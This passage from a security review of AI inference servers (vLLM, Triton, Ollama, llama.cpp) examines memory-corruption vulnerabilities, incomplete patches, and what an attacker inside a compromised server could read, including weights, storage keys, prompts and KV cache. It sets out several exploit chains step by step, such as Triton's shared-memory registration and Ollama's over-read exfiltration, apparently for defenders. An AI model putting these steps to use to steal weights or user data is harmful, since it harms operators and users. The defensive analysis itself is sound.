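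Linux distributions were also slow to release fixes. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for Ubuntu 24.04, with a security notice dated 21 October 2025, but Ubuntu declined to repair three older releases because adapting the change was "too intrusive". Even with Ubuntu's fix installed, a standard vLLM installation would have kept using OpenCV's private copy of FFmpeg.

Some customers were still waiting for a fix after vLLM's disclosure. According to NVD, on 29 June 2026 Red Hat added references to three more updates and listed version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server as affected.

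### What the fixes left in place

vLLM's first fix cleans error messages. A new function searches each message for an address in Python's usual format and removes it before the server replies. A user who sends a broken image still learns that Pillow could not identify it, but not where the object was in memory. The overflow remains possible after this fix, though the attacker is back to guessing among billions of positions.

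The second fix was a newer version of OpenCV, which was supposed to include a repaired FFmpeg. OX Security calls it a fixed release, but a user who opened OpenCV's package 4.13.0.92 reported in a GitHub bug report that it contained FFmpeg 5.1, even though the build files specified 8.0.1. The user thinks OpenCV's build system probably reused an old cached image.

OpenCV's *Releases* dates that package to 3 February, the day after vLLM's disclosure. The previous package, from 15 January, probably had the same problem if the cached image was the cause. The listing in the bug report covers only the package for ARM processors, so the evidence for Intel and AMD servers is weaker, although the reporter says the problem affects OpenCV's published packages generally.

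Debian patched its older version of Pillow, but FFmpeg's developers seem not to have added the fix to version 5.1. In a May 2026 comment on Suckevicz's *CVE-2025-9951 ffmpeg* (2025), a bug report for Fedora's extra packages, a maintainer wrote that FFmpeg 7.1.2 and newer had the fix but 5.1 still seemed vulnerable. A server running vLLM 0.14.1 with one of these OpenCV packages may therefore still have had the overflow.

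Unstructured's *feat*, a change to a document-processing tool, went further and replaced the public OpenCV packages with a custom build without FFmpeg, which removed 14 known vulnerabilities by its developers' count. That works for a document tool, but vLLM's default video loader needs a video decoder. A proposal on GitHub (2026) would at least make OpenCV optional in vLLM, so that operators who don't serve video wouldn't have to install it.

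OpenCV has since released version 5.0.0.93. Operators can list the files inside any of these packages to check which version of FFmpeg they are running. Even the intended upgrade, FFmpeg 8.0.1, falls within the affected range for CVE-2026-8461, a later out-of-bounds write. AhnLab's *FFmpeg Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-8461)* tells users of the 8.0 series to install 8.0.3.

### The address leak returns

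The first fix also had a gap. vLLM can imitate several AI companies' programming interfaces, and its developers had added the cleaning function to the routes that imitate OpenAI's. On 15 January 2026, six days after that fix, they added routes that imitate Anthropic's without it. Aizen (2026), in *PYSEC-2026-3408*, found that these routes responded to a broken image with the same kind of address, which again cut the candidates from about 4 billion to about 8.

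vLLM also had a general error handler that cleaned messages, but it ran only when an error escaped from the code handling a request. The new routes caught their own errors and wrote their own replies, so the general handler had nothing to do. Live speech transcription had a similar problem because it used WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way connections, whose messages did not pass through that handler. By 26 May Aizen had counted five lines of code that could still send uncleaned errors to users.

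NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail*, published on 22 June, lists 0.23.1rc0 as the first fixed version. A server running an earlier version could have had both the new leak and the old FFmpeg, the two parts of the original attack. Aizen reported only the leak, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the full attack still worked on such a server. An operator who stopped updating at 0.14.1 may therefore still be at risk.

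Aizen proposed cleaning the five remaining messages and adding a final check on every outgoing error, so that a programmer who adds a route does not have to remember to call the cleaning function. Aizen also wanted the function to recognise more ways of writing an address. Such a filter is hard to get right because someone has to anticipate everything it should remove. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes a later leak in which the function removed memory addresses but let through internal file paths, which can contain usernames. A fixed message such as "invalid image", with the details kept in the operator's log, would be safer and only slightly less helpful to users.

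### Later bugs in vLLM's media code

GitLab's list for 2026 includes many more media vulnerabilities, but none of the later entries describes another takeover through a video decoder. Most let an attacker exhaust memory. One could expose files because the code that prepares images and audio for the MiMo-V2-Omni model fetched links and opened local files without the checks that vLLM applies elsewhere. A user could make the server request internal addresses or read files from its own disk.

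Several of the memory problems came from settings that users can include with a request. On servers for Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, adding 74 bytes of settings raised the API server's peak memory use from about 2.4 GB to 14.3 GB. Another video loader built a list of frame numbers as long as the user asked for, even if the video had only a few frames.

Audio files could also act as decompression bombs. vLLM limited decoded audio to 600 seconds in its transcription service but not in chat, where a file of a few kilobytes could expand to several gigabytes. The transcription service also limited uploads to 25 MB, but it checked the size only after reading the whole file into memory.

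Users could also choose the video decoder. GitLab describes requests that selected NVIDIA's GPU decoder on a server that normally used OpenCV, which took up GPU memory the operator had not set aside for decoding. If requests can also select the other installed decoders, changing vLLM's default would not be enough to stop an attacker from reaching FFmpeg. The operator would have to remove OpenCV or stop requests from choosing the decoder.

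## Memory bugs in request handling, shared memory and model-file loading

A model server with no image or video decoders would still have plenty of native code (machine code compiled from languages such as C and C++) that handles untrusted data. The server has to parse web requests, pass data between its own processes and, in some cases, load model files that other people made. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported memory bugs in all three tasks.

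The affected programs are quite different from vLLM. NVIDIA's Triton is an inference server for models from many machine-learning frameworks, and much of its core is written in C++. Ollama, written mostly in Go, lets people run open models on their own hardware. llama.cpp is a C and C++ library that does the model calculations in Ollama and many desktop apps.

### Triton and the request in half a million pieces

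A newly hired engineer at the security company Trail of Bits found two bugs in Triton, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, during a training exercise. According to the company's *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*, the engineer ran Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, and it flagged several uses of the function alloca.

The alloca function takes memory from the stack, the region where each running function keeps its temporary data. It is fast, and safe as long as the amount is small. The stack has a maximum size, typically 8 MB on Linux, and alloca doesn't check whether the requested amount fits.

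Triton stored each incoming request in segments and used alloca to make a list of them, at 16 bytes per segment. A typical request has one segment, so the engineer first took the problem for a theoretical one. However, HTTP lets a client send a request in chunks without announcing the total length, and the standard sets no limit on the number of chunks. Chunks don't correspond exactly to segments, but a flood of tiny chunks can produce a very large number of segments. A chunk with one byte of content takes six bytes to send. If each chunk creates one segment, 500,000 of them need

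- 500,000 × 6 = 3,000,000 bytes of network traffic
- 500,000 × 16 = 8,000,000 bytes of stack

This fits what Trail of Bits observed, which was that a request of about 3 MB crashed a server with default settings.

The same pattern appeared in the code for many routes, including those for running, listing, loading and unloading models. Triton leaves authentication off by default for most of these routes. A server that exposed only the route for running a model would still have been vulnerable, although a proxy that combined the chunks before forwarding them might have prevented the crash.

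The engineer then tried to turn the crash into code execution. A test program sent many different patterns of chunks, recorded the server's state after each crash, and restarted it. Some patterns gave the engineer a degree of control over memory, but none led to code execution.

The official descriptions go further. Both bugs have a severity score of 9.8, and a notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists code execution among the possible effects of CVE-2025-23311. Trail of Bits also considers code execution realistic and cites another company's work on Triton, but this is weak support because that work relied on different bugs. A better argument is that the operating system usually leaves only a small off-limits gap next to the stack. A program that runs into the gap crashes, but one very large alloca request can jump over it and reach memory used for something else. Whether an attacker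 could use this to control Triton is still unknown.

NVIDIA's fix puts the list on the heap and makes the server return an error if it can't get enough memory. NVIDIA released the fix in Triton 25.07 on 4 August 2025, along with tests to catch similar mistakes. At least one of the two bugs had been in the code for more than five years.

### Triton's internal memory, opened by name

The security company Wiz published the other work on Triton, *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, on the day of NVIDIA's release. It describes a chain of three vulnerabilities in the Python backend, CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. This backend runs models written in Python, and several of Triton's other backends depend on it.

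The Python backend has a C++ part and a separate process that loads and runs the model. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region that more than one process can open by name. This is faster than copying the data back and forth.

Triton offers shared memory to its clients for the same reason. A client on the same machine can put a large input in a region of its own and tell Triton where to find it. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* identifies each registered region by a name, the key of the underlying memory object, an offset and a size.

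The attack combined the internal use with the public one:

1. The attacker sends a very large request. Triton can't enlarge its internal region enough to hold it, and returns an error message that includes the region's key.
2. The attacker registers that key through the public interface. Triton accepts it without checking whether the region belongs to a client.
3. The attacker sends ordinary inference requests that use the region for input or output, and so reads from it or writes to it.

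The key contained an identifier with 122 random bits, so nobody could have guessed it. It worked like a password, and the error message revealed it. Address randomisation, which vLLM's leaked address helped an attacker bypass, does not protect against the three steps above, because the operating system finds the region by its key, wherever the region is in memory.

In these steps, the attacker can also do damage without writing past the end of a buffer, because the region itself contains Triton's control data. Triton needed to check who owned the region, and a length check or a memory-safe language would not have helped.

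The region contains data structures with pointers, and a queue of messages between the two processes. According to Wiz, an attacker could change a pointer to make Triton access memory outside the region, or forge messages to reach further bugs. Wiz did not publish the last step, from controlling the region to running commands, so others can't check it from Wiz's account. It is still plausible, because an attacker who can change pointers in a C++ program can often take the program over.

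The official records for the three vulnerabilities are short. OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) clearly covers the first step and gives the vulnerability a severity score of 7.5. The other two records seem to cover the memory access that follows. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write that might lead to remote code execution and scores it 8.1. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-23334 as an out-of-bounds read.

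Another team competing in Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, found a bug in nearby code. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) says that an attacker without a login could combine it with other vulnerabilities to run code as root, the account with the most privileges. This makes Wiz's claim of a full takeover somewhat easier to believe.

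Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07 of both the server and the Python backend. The fix may have been incomplete. Six weeks later, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) disclosed another vulnerability that could let an attacker identify, access and corrupt the Python backend's shared memory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23329* lists all versions before 25.08 as affected, including 25.07. NVIDIA mentions only denial of service as a possible result.

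### Ollama and the tensor larger than its data

The Triton attacks use web requests, while exploiting CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama requires a model file. Ollama stores models in GGUF files, which start with a header, followed by a list of tensors giving each one's shape and number type, and then the numbers themselves. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security company that published the vulnerability, explains how a false entry in the tensor list could disclose the server's memory.

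The bug was in the code for quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save space. To convert a tensor, Ollama multiplied its dimensions to get the number of elements, then read that many without checking that the file contained that much data.

Suiche (2026), in *Bleeding Llama*, a post written by an AI agent, gives a small example. A tensor has a declared shape of 4,096 elements with two bytes each, but the file contains only 256 bytes of data for it:

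- declared size: 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes
- actual size: 256 bytes
- read past the end: 8,192 − 256 = 7,936 bytes

The post's numbers are useful, but it attributes the leaked bytes to old data left in a new buffer, which doesn't fit because Go fills new buffers with zeros. According to Cyera, the extra bytes come from whatever lies after the file's data in the heap. Cyera's test file declared a million elements, which would take about 2 MB at two bytes each.

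Go should normally prevent this. Go programs handle arrays through slices, which combine a pointer with a length. Go checks every access against that length and stops the program with an error, called a panic, if the access is out of bounds. Go's "unsafe" package lets programmers bypass these checks, usually for speed or to work with C code. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) explains that Ollama used this package to make a slice whose length came from the file, so any check against that length would have been useless. A C function then converted the numbers one by one, with no check of its own. According to Cyera, this was the only place where Ollama used the unsafe package.

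Stray bytes in a picture usually reach only the model, but those in Ollama could get back to the attacker. Ollama saved the converted numbers, including the stray bytes, as a new model file. Converting 16-bit numbers to 32 bits loses no information, so an attacker who chose that conversion could recover the original bytes. The attacker could then use Ollama's function for uploading models to a registry to send the file to an address outside the operator's control.

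Cyera tried this on a server where three users were chatting with a Llama 3.1 model. The resulting file contained users' prompts, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables (settings that often include access keys). The attack required three requests and no login. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026) mentions only a possible crash, which badly understates the risk.

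An attacker must be able to upload a file and create a model from it, which is easier on Ollama because it doesn't require a login. Cyera states that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, and estimates that about 300,000 servers are on the public internet. That default doesn't seem to apply to every version, since The Hacker News describes a Windows client that accepts connections only from the same computer.

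According to Cyera, Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the bug by adding a check of each tensor's element count against the actual size of the buffer before the conversion starts. In the example above, Ollama would compare 8,192 with 256 and reject the file.

Many operators probably didn't know they needed the update. Cyera reported the bug on 2 February 2026, and Ollama's developers shared a proposed fix on 25 February. Cyera warned them that users might not treat the new version as urgent if nobody labelled it a security fix. The CVE record did not appear until 1 May, partly because Cyera's request to MITRE went unanswered for weeks.

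CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published a warning on 22 April about what is very likely the same bug, under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. Its description of the missing check, the unsafe package and the upload function closely matches Cyera's. CERT/CC said it had been unable to reach Ollama's developers and that no patch was available, although the developers had shown Cyera a fix two months earlier. CERT/CC also mentions writing to heap memory, but Cyera's account supports only reading.

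### Use after free in llama.cpp

The C and C++ code for reading GGUF files has had worse bugs than Ollama's. Databricks' *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes several from 2024 in ggml, the library on which llama.cpp is built. In one of them, the program read the length of a string from the file and requested a buffer one byte longer. If the length was the largest possible 64-bit number, adding one wrapped it round to zero. The program then copied the string into a tiny buffer using the original, enormous length. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes another integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, which its developers have since fixed.

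In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) of Cyera reported ten more vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. They concentrated on three places where less trusted data or code meets the library's native code: Android apps, the bundled web server, and GGUF files. In the Android code and the web server, they looked for memory that one thread could release while another was still using it. They wrote down the normal order of events for a single thread, placed two threads side by side on a timeline, and tried to reproduce any dangerous overlap in a test.

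Two of the ten, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, affect llama-server, the web server that comes with llama.cpp. An operator can set it to unload the model after a period without requests, which frees memory for other work. The bug occurs when a request arrives at the wrong moment:

1. A worker thread receives a request and checks that the model is loaded.
2. The worker releases its lock and starts to parse the request, which takes a while if the request is large.
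3. The main thread finds that the idle period is over and releases the model's memory.
4. The worker uses an old pointer to the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it needs to process the text.

The released object is 17,816 bytes long. An attacker can send other requests with text of about that length, hoping the server stores the text in the memory the object occupied. Tokarev and Itach managed this about once in 100 attempts on Linux, and the worker then tried to read from an address they had chosen. They did not go on to run commands, which would also have required defeating address randomisation and building a fake vocabulary good enough for the server to keep running.

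The term "RCE" (remote code execution) in the title of MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) therefore overstates what the researchers showed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* also describes the result as code execution, but notes that the attacker has to hit a narrow time window. NVD's *CVE-2026-43632* covers the same stale pointer in six other routes, which handle tasks such as counting tokens. These routes skip the server's main queue, which Tokarev and Itach think makes the timing easier.

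Anyone who can send requests to llama-server can attempt the attack, and the server doesn't require a login by default. It works only if the operator has turned on idle unloading, though, so many servers will not be vulnerable. The other bugs that the researchers discuss are harder to reach from a network:

- In a sample Android app, leaving the chat screen could release a 648-byte object while the model was still running. Tokarev and Itach report that they achieved code execution, but only with the app's own permissions. An attacker would also need some influence over what the app did and when.
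- One function multiplied sizes without checking for overflow. The program that calls llama.cpp normally supplies these sizes.
- Another overflow occurred when llama.cpp restored a saved session. This matters if someone untrusted can write the saved file.

The developers were slow to fix these problems. Tokarev and Itach sent their first report in July 2025, and the project closed several of their reports without a fix. When the two checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten vulnerabilities remained, including both in llama-server. They have published their own patches for these five. A proper fix for the server bugs would clear the old pointer when the model is unloaded and keep the lock until the worker has finished with the vocabulary. Operators who can't patch can leave idle unloading off.

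The official range of affected versions could also easily mislead operators into thinking that a newer build is safe. It ends at build b9060, but the researchers still found both server bugs in build b9445.

### How much of the problem comes from model files

Sen, Longoria and Liu, in *LIMA*, a paper for the 2026 WOOT conference on attack techniques, looked at model files more systematically. They collected 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama and LocalAI, a server for running models on one's own machines. Each of the three authors classified every vulnerability by its cause, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They attributed 25 of the 60, or 42%, to malicious model files:

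| What the file could do | Vulnerabilities | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt memory | 11 | llama.cpp |
| Crash the server or exhaust its memory | 7 | Ollama |
| Read, write or delete other files, or steal a login token | 4 | Ollama |
| Run code contained in the model file | 3 | vLLM and llama.cpp |

Memory corruption through model files accounts for 11 of the 60 vulnerabilities, or 18%, not 42%. Another seven, all in vLLM, come from Python's pickle format, whose files can run code when a program loads them. The counts depend on where people have looked, since the dataset contains only vulnerabilities that someone reported and the US National Vulnerability Database listed.

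Sen and colleagues found that the same unchecked numbers in GGUF headers tended to corrupt memory in llama.cpp and to crash Ollama, which is written in Go. In one of Ollama's bugs, it read a length from the file as an unsigned 64-bit number and converted it to a signed one. In eight bits, the same conversion turns 128 into −128. Ollama checked that the length was not larger than its buffer, so a negative number passed. When Ollama then tried to use the negative length, Go stopped it with a panic. C has no such protection, and similar mix-ups between signed and unsigned numbers caused two vulnerabilities in llama.cpp in 2025.

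A crash is much less serious than a takeover, but it still lets a stranger shut down the service. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-65315* describes an Ollama bug in which a file smaller than 1 KB can crash the whole server. The file declares huge lengths, and Ollama requests that much memory without checking how much of the file is left. CVE-2026-7482 did more than crash Ollama only because the programmers had switched off Go's memory-safety protection in that part of the code.

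Sen and colleagues also built a testing tool that creates files and requests from known bug patterns, sends them to a running server, and checks for crashes, panics or leaked data. It ran 33 tests in just over four minutes and found seven new vulnerabilities. Two were in Ollama, including the negative-length bug. Three were in LocalAI. The most serious of these let a user import a model configuration containing a command, which the server then ran. The last two were in llama.cpp, which could run out of stack space when a user asked for output in a format with thousands of nested levels.

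None of the seven is a new heap overflow, and the tool can't determine whether an attacker could turn a crash into something worse. Its results show that a bug fixed in one program can remain in another. In 2024 llama.cpp had a heap overflow that could be triggered by a file declaring a very large number of metadata entries. The current version handled such a file safely, but LocalAI's separate Go library tried to reserve memory for more than four billion entries, and the operating system killed the server.

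The paper also claims that 13 known vulnerabilities were still unpatched in the latest stable releases, but this looks wrong for the nine in vLLM. The tests used vLLM 0.8.3. Version 0.14.1 was out by February 2026, and the paper cites web pages accessed in March, so it was finished after that release. At most, the claim holds for the other four vulnerabilities, which were in Ollama and LocalAI.

Most of the memory-corruption fixes in the dataset were small, often a single check of a number in the header against a limit. Scanning files on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face is unlikely to replace these fixes. According to Sen and colleagues, existing scanners look mainly for harmful behaviour or dangerous formats such as pickle, so they can miss a GGUF file with a false length.

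### Who has to supply the input

The severity scores of these bugs are mostly close together, but the access an attacker needs varies a lot.

| Bug | What the attacker supplies | Who can supply it | What researchers have shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, request chunks | One request of about 3 MB | Anyone who can send a request to the model | A crash |
| Triton, shared memory | A large request, then a registration and further requests | Anyone who can also reach the shared-memory routes | How to read and write the internal region, but not the takeover |
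| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | A GGUF file | Anyone who can create and upload models | Disclosure of prompts and environment variables |
| llama-server, idle unloading | Well-timed requests | Anyone who can send requests, if idle unloading is on | A read from an address of the attacker's choice |
| llama.cpp, GGUF reader | A GGUF file | Anyone who can get the operator to load it | Overflows in the code that reads the file |

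If a server has no login, a stranger who can use a model can probably load one too. Ollama, for example, offers chatting with a model and creating one through the same interface. A proxy that forwards only chat requests would have blocked the attack on Ollama and the registration step in Triton. It might not have stopped the chunked request, because the faulty code was also in Triton's route for running models.

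A company that serves only models it trained itself has little reason to load a GGUF file from outside on its main servers. Its researchers may still download open models to compare with their own, perhaps on machines with access to valuable data. Hosting companies that run customers' fine-tuned models can't refuse outside model files without giving up that service.

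## What an attacker inside the server can read

After a successful exploit, the attacker's commands run with the permissions of the process that decoded the file. They can open the same files, use the same credentials and make the same network connections as the server's own code. In vLLM, that process is the API server, and the weights are in the memory of separate GPU worker processes. This separation gives limited protection because an operating system mainly protects one user account's data from other accounts, and vLLM's processes normally share an account.

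### Processes that share an account

A single command starts all of vLLM's processes, so they can open the same files unless the operator arranges otherwise. They can usually also read each other's environment variables, and vLLM's security guide warns that storage keys kept there may be readable by other processes under the same account.

Reading another process's memory is harder. Ubuntu, for example, by default lets a process inspect only the memory of processes it started, directly or indirectly. That limit may not stop an attacker in the API server, because in a standard installation the API server starts the engine core, which starts the workers.

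An attacker may not need to read the workers' memory. The API server can make the engine run a chosen function by sending it a remote procedure call. The vLLM project offers this over HTTP only in a development mode and calls it "extremely dangerous". However, plug-ins for the API server can use the same mechanism in normal operation, so an attacker who controls the API server presumably can too.

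Depending on the model, Triton runs the backend either inside the main server process or in a separate one. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* explains that a backend's code has the same access to files, credentials and the network as its process, and that Triton does not sandbox it. With the Python backend, the weights are in the separate process that runs the model. NVIDIA's *Python-based Backends* gives vLLM as an example of a backend built on the Python backend.

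Operators choose where to decode media for Triton. A separate program can decode pictures before they reach Triton, or a Python model can do it. NVIDIA's *Model Repository*, which documents an older release, describes a third option, in which Triton runs DALI, NVIDIA's library for loading and decoding media, as if it were a model. If the decoder and the main model both run inside the server process, an attacker who exploits a decoder bug is inside the process that holds the weights.

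The Python backend's shared memory can also contain a lot of user data. On SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models, shared memory can take up to half of a machine's memory. Other processes running under the same user account can normally open it.

NVIDIA recommends running Triton without root privileges, and its containers include an ordinary account for this purpose. This limits the damage an attacker can do to the rest of the container but doesn't protect the model from theft, because the account must be able to read the model's files. An attacker would normally need another bug or a configuration mistake to reach the host machine from the container.

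In Dynamo, which worker an attacker reaches can depend on the file type. According to NVIDIA's documentation, operators can send images to a separate worker that runs only the image encoder, but the language-model worker processes video. An attacker who exploited a bug in the video software would therefore start closer to the main weights.

### Weight files and the keys that fetch them

The easiest copy of the weights to steal is often the one on disk. The workers read the weight files at start-up, and the API server can normally read them too because it runs under the same account. An attacker who takes over the decoding process can then steal the weights without accessing the GPU.

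An operator can prevent this by running the API server in a container without the weight files, or under an account that cannot open them. The API server needs some small files that usually come in the same directory, such as the tokeniser's vocabulary, so sharing the whole directory is convenient but risky.

Many operators keep their weights in cloud storage. Triton can load models from Google, Amazon and Microsoft's storage services, and it reads the keys from environment variables or a file on the local disk. The file can hold different keys for different storage locations, and NVIDIA's example has two sets for each company. An attacker who reads such a file might gain access to models that this server never loads.

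NVIDIA's *Model Download* describes a similar setup for NIM, its ready-made containers for serving models. The operator passes Amazon keys into the container as environment variables. On Google's cloud, the container can instead request temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that virtual machines can reach. This avoids leaving a permanent key on the disk, but a hijacked decoder on the same machine can often request temporary credentials too.

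What an attacker can do with a stolen key depends on its permissions. A key that can read only one model's directory exposes only files the server already had. A key for the whole storage account could expose every model the operator keeps there, and one with write permission would let the attacker replace the weights. Some keys also work from outside the operator's network, so the attacker could download the files without sending them through the server.

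The server needs the weight files only while it loads the model, so the operator could revoke its access afterwards. But a crashed server has to load the weights again. A program must then restore access automatically, and it has to run where an attacker in the API server can't control it.

### Weights in memory and models split across machines

Weights usually pass through the host's memory on their way to the GPU. Linux also caches recently read files in spare memory, but this gives the attacker little extra access, since a program still needs permission to open a file before it can read the cached copy.

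While the model is running, the weights are in GPU memory. The GPU driver gives each process a separate address space, so code in the API server can't directly read a worker's data, even if both processes can use the same GPU. The attacker has to run code inside the worker or make the worker copy the weights out. Controlling the decoding process alone isn't enough to do either, but remote procedure calls may make it possible.

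With a large model, each worker holds only part of the weights, known as a shard. vLLM's documentation gives the example of an 810 GB model on 16 GPUs. vLLM divides the weights while loading them, so each worker stores about 50 GB and never needs room for the whole model. If the GPUs are in two machines with eight each, the amounts are as follows:

| What the attacker can read | Amount | Share of the model |
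|---|---|---|
| GPU memory of one worker | 50.6 GB | 1/16 |
| GPU memory of all workers on one machine | 405 GB | 1/2 |
| Storage that contains the weight files | 810 GB | All |

A shard is not a working model by itself. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of each layer, while in pipeline parallelism it holds only some of the layers, but in full. A thief with half the weights would still need to steal the other half or train a replacement for it.

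Adding GPUs doesn't always reduce the share of the model that each one holds, because some may hold duplicates. Another of vLLM's examples has eight GPUs running four copies of a model, with two GPUs per copy. An attacker who can read both workers for one copy can obtain the whole model.

Splitting a model across machines also gives little protection if an attacker who takes over one machine can reach the others. To run a split model, vLLM can use Ray, a framework for running Python programs on a cluster. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any machine in it, and vLLM's developers treat all the machines in the cluster as equally trusted. An attacker who has taken over the process that directs the workers could therefore collect every worker's shard of the weights.

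In this setup, vLLM also copies the directing process's environment variables to the workers on other machines, except for a few worker-specific settings and any names the operator has excluded. A storage key meant only for the API server can end up on every machine. Excluding the key is sensible but, according to vLLM's guide, not a meaningful barrier by itself, because anyone with access to Ray can already run code on the workers.

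Traffic between the machines is unencrypted by default. vLLM sends much of it through PyTorch, a machine-learning library that accepts connections without checking who is connecting. During normal serving, this traffic is mostly intermediate results, so eavesdropping threatens users' data more than the weights.

Old versions of vLLM gave an attacker more direct routes from one machine to another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes how the main machine could send data that the others loaded unsafely, and NVD's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail* describes a flaw in the code that transfers attention state between machines. Both flaws affect only the old V0 engine, which vLLM's developers turned off by default in version 0.8.0. They chose to leave the first flaw in place because fixing it would have required extensive changes.

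### Prompts, pictures and attention state

An attacker who keeps control of the API server can record new prompts, pictures and answers as they pass through, along with any API keys that callers send with their requests. Wiz says its Triton attack could be used to intercept user data, but it did not demonstrate this.

Some data stays on the server after it has sent its answer. vLLM caches processed media and the image encoder's output so it doesn't have to repeat the work when the same picture arrives again. It can also cache downloaded images, video and audio, but this is off by default.

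The KV cache is another record of each conversation. It holds the attention state, which is a set of intermediate numbers the model stores for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for the next one. On a vLLM server the cache is usually in GPU memory, so an attacker needs the same access to the workers to read it as to read the weights. vLLM can reuse the stored state for later requests that begin with the same text, so it may remain after the original request has finished.

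The numbers in the KV cache can reveal users' prompts. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed prompts from cached model state. vLLM lets operators give each customer a secret value, called a salt, so that only requests with the same salt can share cached state. This makes it harder for customers to guess each other's prompts from response times, but it doesn't encrypt the cache, so it doesn't protect prompts from an attacker who can read the workers' memory.

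An attacker can also use the server's files to get back in later. vLLM caches compiled code and other data on disk and loads them without checking whether anyone has altered them. Some of the cache formats can run code when loaded. The guide recommends that only the server's own account be able to write to the cache directory, but after an exploit the attacker is using that account. An operator who fixes the decoder and restarts the server should therefore also delete these caches.

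### Memory that the server released but did not erase

Programs usually release memory without erasing it, so the old contents remain until something overwrites them. An attacker may therefore find prompts from users who left before the attack. This leftover data also makes out-of-bounds reads more harmful, because they can expose it without the attacker running any code.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much text llama.cpp leaves in memory, using four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They put a different random identifier in each prompt, waited for the model's answer, copied the server's memory, and searched the copy for the identifiers. Each identifier had 122 random bits, so a chance match was practically impossible. For these tests, they assumed that the attacker was running an ordinary program under the same account as the server, which is close to the position of someone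 who has taken over a decoder.

A single request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. In a longer test, 12 simulated users took turns on the same server, and the researchers could afterwards recover prompts from 11 of them, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 MB. The server had made these copies during ordinary work, such as parsing the request, inserting the prompt into a chat template, and moving growing text into larger buffers.

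The researchers then changed the server so that it erased the KV cache and some of the text after use. The number of copies fell to 78 and the recovered data to about 3.4 MB, but prompts from 11 of the 12 users remained. To protect a user, the server would have had to erase every copy of that user's prompt. Erasing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%, but that figure doesn't include the time needed to erase all the text.

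Running part of the model on a GPU did not remove the problem. With one model set up this way, the researchers found nine identifiers in the host's memory after one request, and 16 after two more. In a separate measurement, the original nine were still there after ten seconds without requests. After the server shut down, they found none in the memory regions they examined.

The result for 12 users comes from a single memory snapshot, so the exact proportion is uncertain. vLLM's API server is largely written in Python, which also doesn't normally erase text when it frees memory, so vLLM probably leaves remnants too, but there could be far more or far fewer of them.

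Log files can keep prompts much longer than memory does. Ibrahim and colleagues found readable prompts in the logs of LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, days after the requests. The installation they tested logged sensitive data by default, and after they turned this off, they found no new prompts in the logs. They found no prompts in Ollama's logs. An attacker needs only permission to read the logs, which the server's own account often has.

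The same study tested saved conversations in llama-server. If the operator enables this feature, the server can write a conversation's state to disk and restore it later. The server required a valid API key but did not check whose conversation the caller was restoring. One client restored another's conversation in all 200 attempts, and the model repeated the other client's secret in 126 of them. Two models repeated it every time, and another only once in 50 attempts. An attacker inside the server wouldn't need this flaw, because the server's account can read the saved files directly.

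### Encryption at rest and confidential computing

Encryption at rest keeps stored files encrypted, which protects the weights if someone steals a disk or copies a backup without the key. But on a running server with an encrypted disk, the operating system decrypts the files for any program with permission to open them, including one that an attacker controls.

An operator could encrypt the weight files separately and give the key only to the workers. This helps against an attacker who has taken over the API server, provided that the server can't obtain the key or send the workers arbitrary commands. The workers still have to decrypt the weights before using them, because computing with encrypted weights is far too slow for a large language model. Anyone who takes over a worker can therefore read the weights.

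Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the host's software cannot read it. NVIDIA has offered a similar mode on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. It encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU, and the hardware blocks the host from reading the GPU's protected memory.

The owner of the weights also needs to know what software is running in the protected virtual machine. Through a process called attestation, the hardware can provide a signed measurement, similar to a fingerprint, of the software that started there. A separate key server checks the measurement and releases the decryption key for the weights only if it matches an approved version. A company can then run its model on a cloud provider's machines without giving the provider's administrators a readable copy.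 This also helps protect the weights if an attacker has taken over the host.

Memory encryption does not stop an attack through a decoder inside the protected virtual machine, because the processor decrypts memory for the code running there, including the attacker's code after the exploit. Attestation may not reveal the problem either. It normally measures the software at start-up, so a server with a vulnerable decoder can match the approved fingerprint, and a heap overflow changes what the program does only after that check.

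Confidential computing is more useful against this kind of attack if the decoder runs in a separate virtual machine. The key server can then release the key to the machine that runs the model but not to the one that decodes images. A hijacked decoder would still expose users' pictures, and the attacker could try to exploit the connection to the model's machine, so that connection should accept only decoded pixels of a fixed size and format.

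## Copying the weights out and limiting outbound traffic

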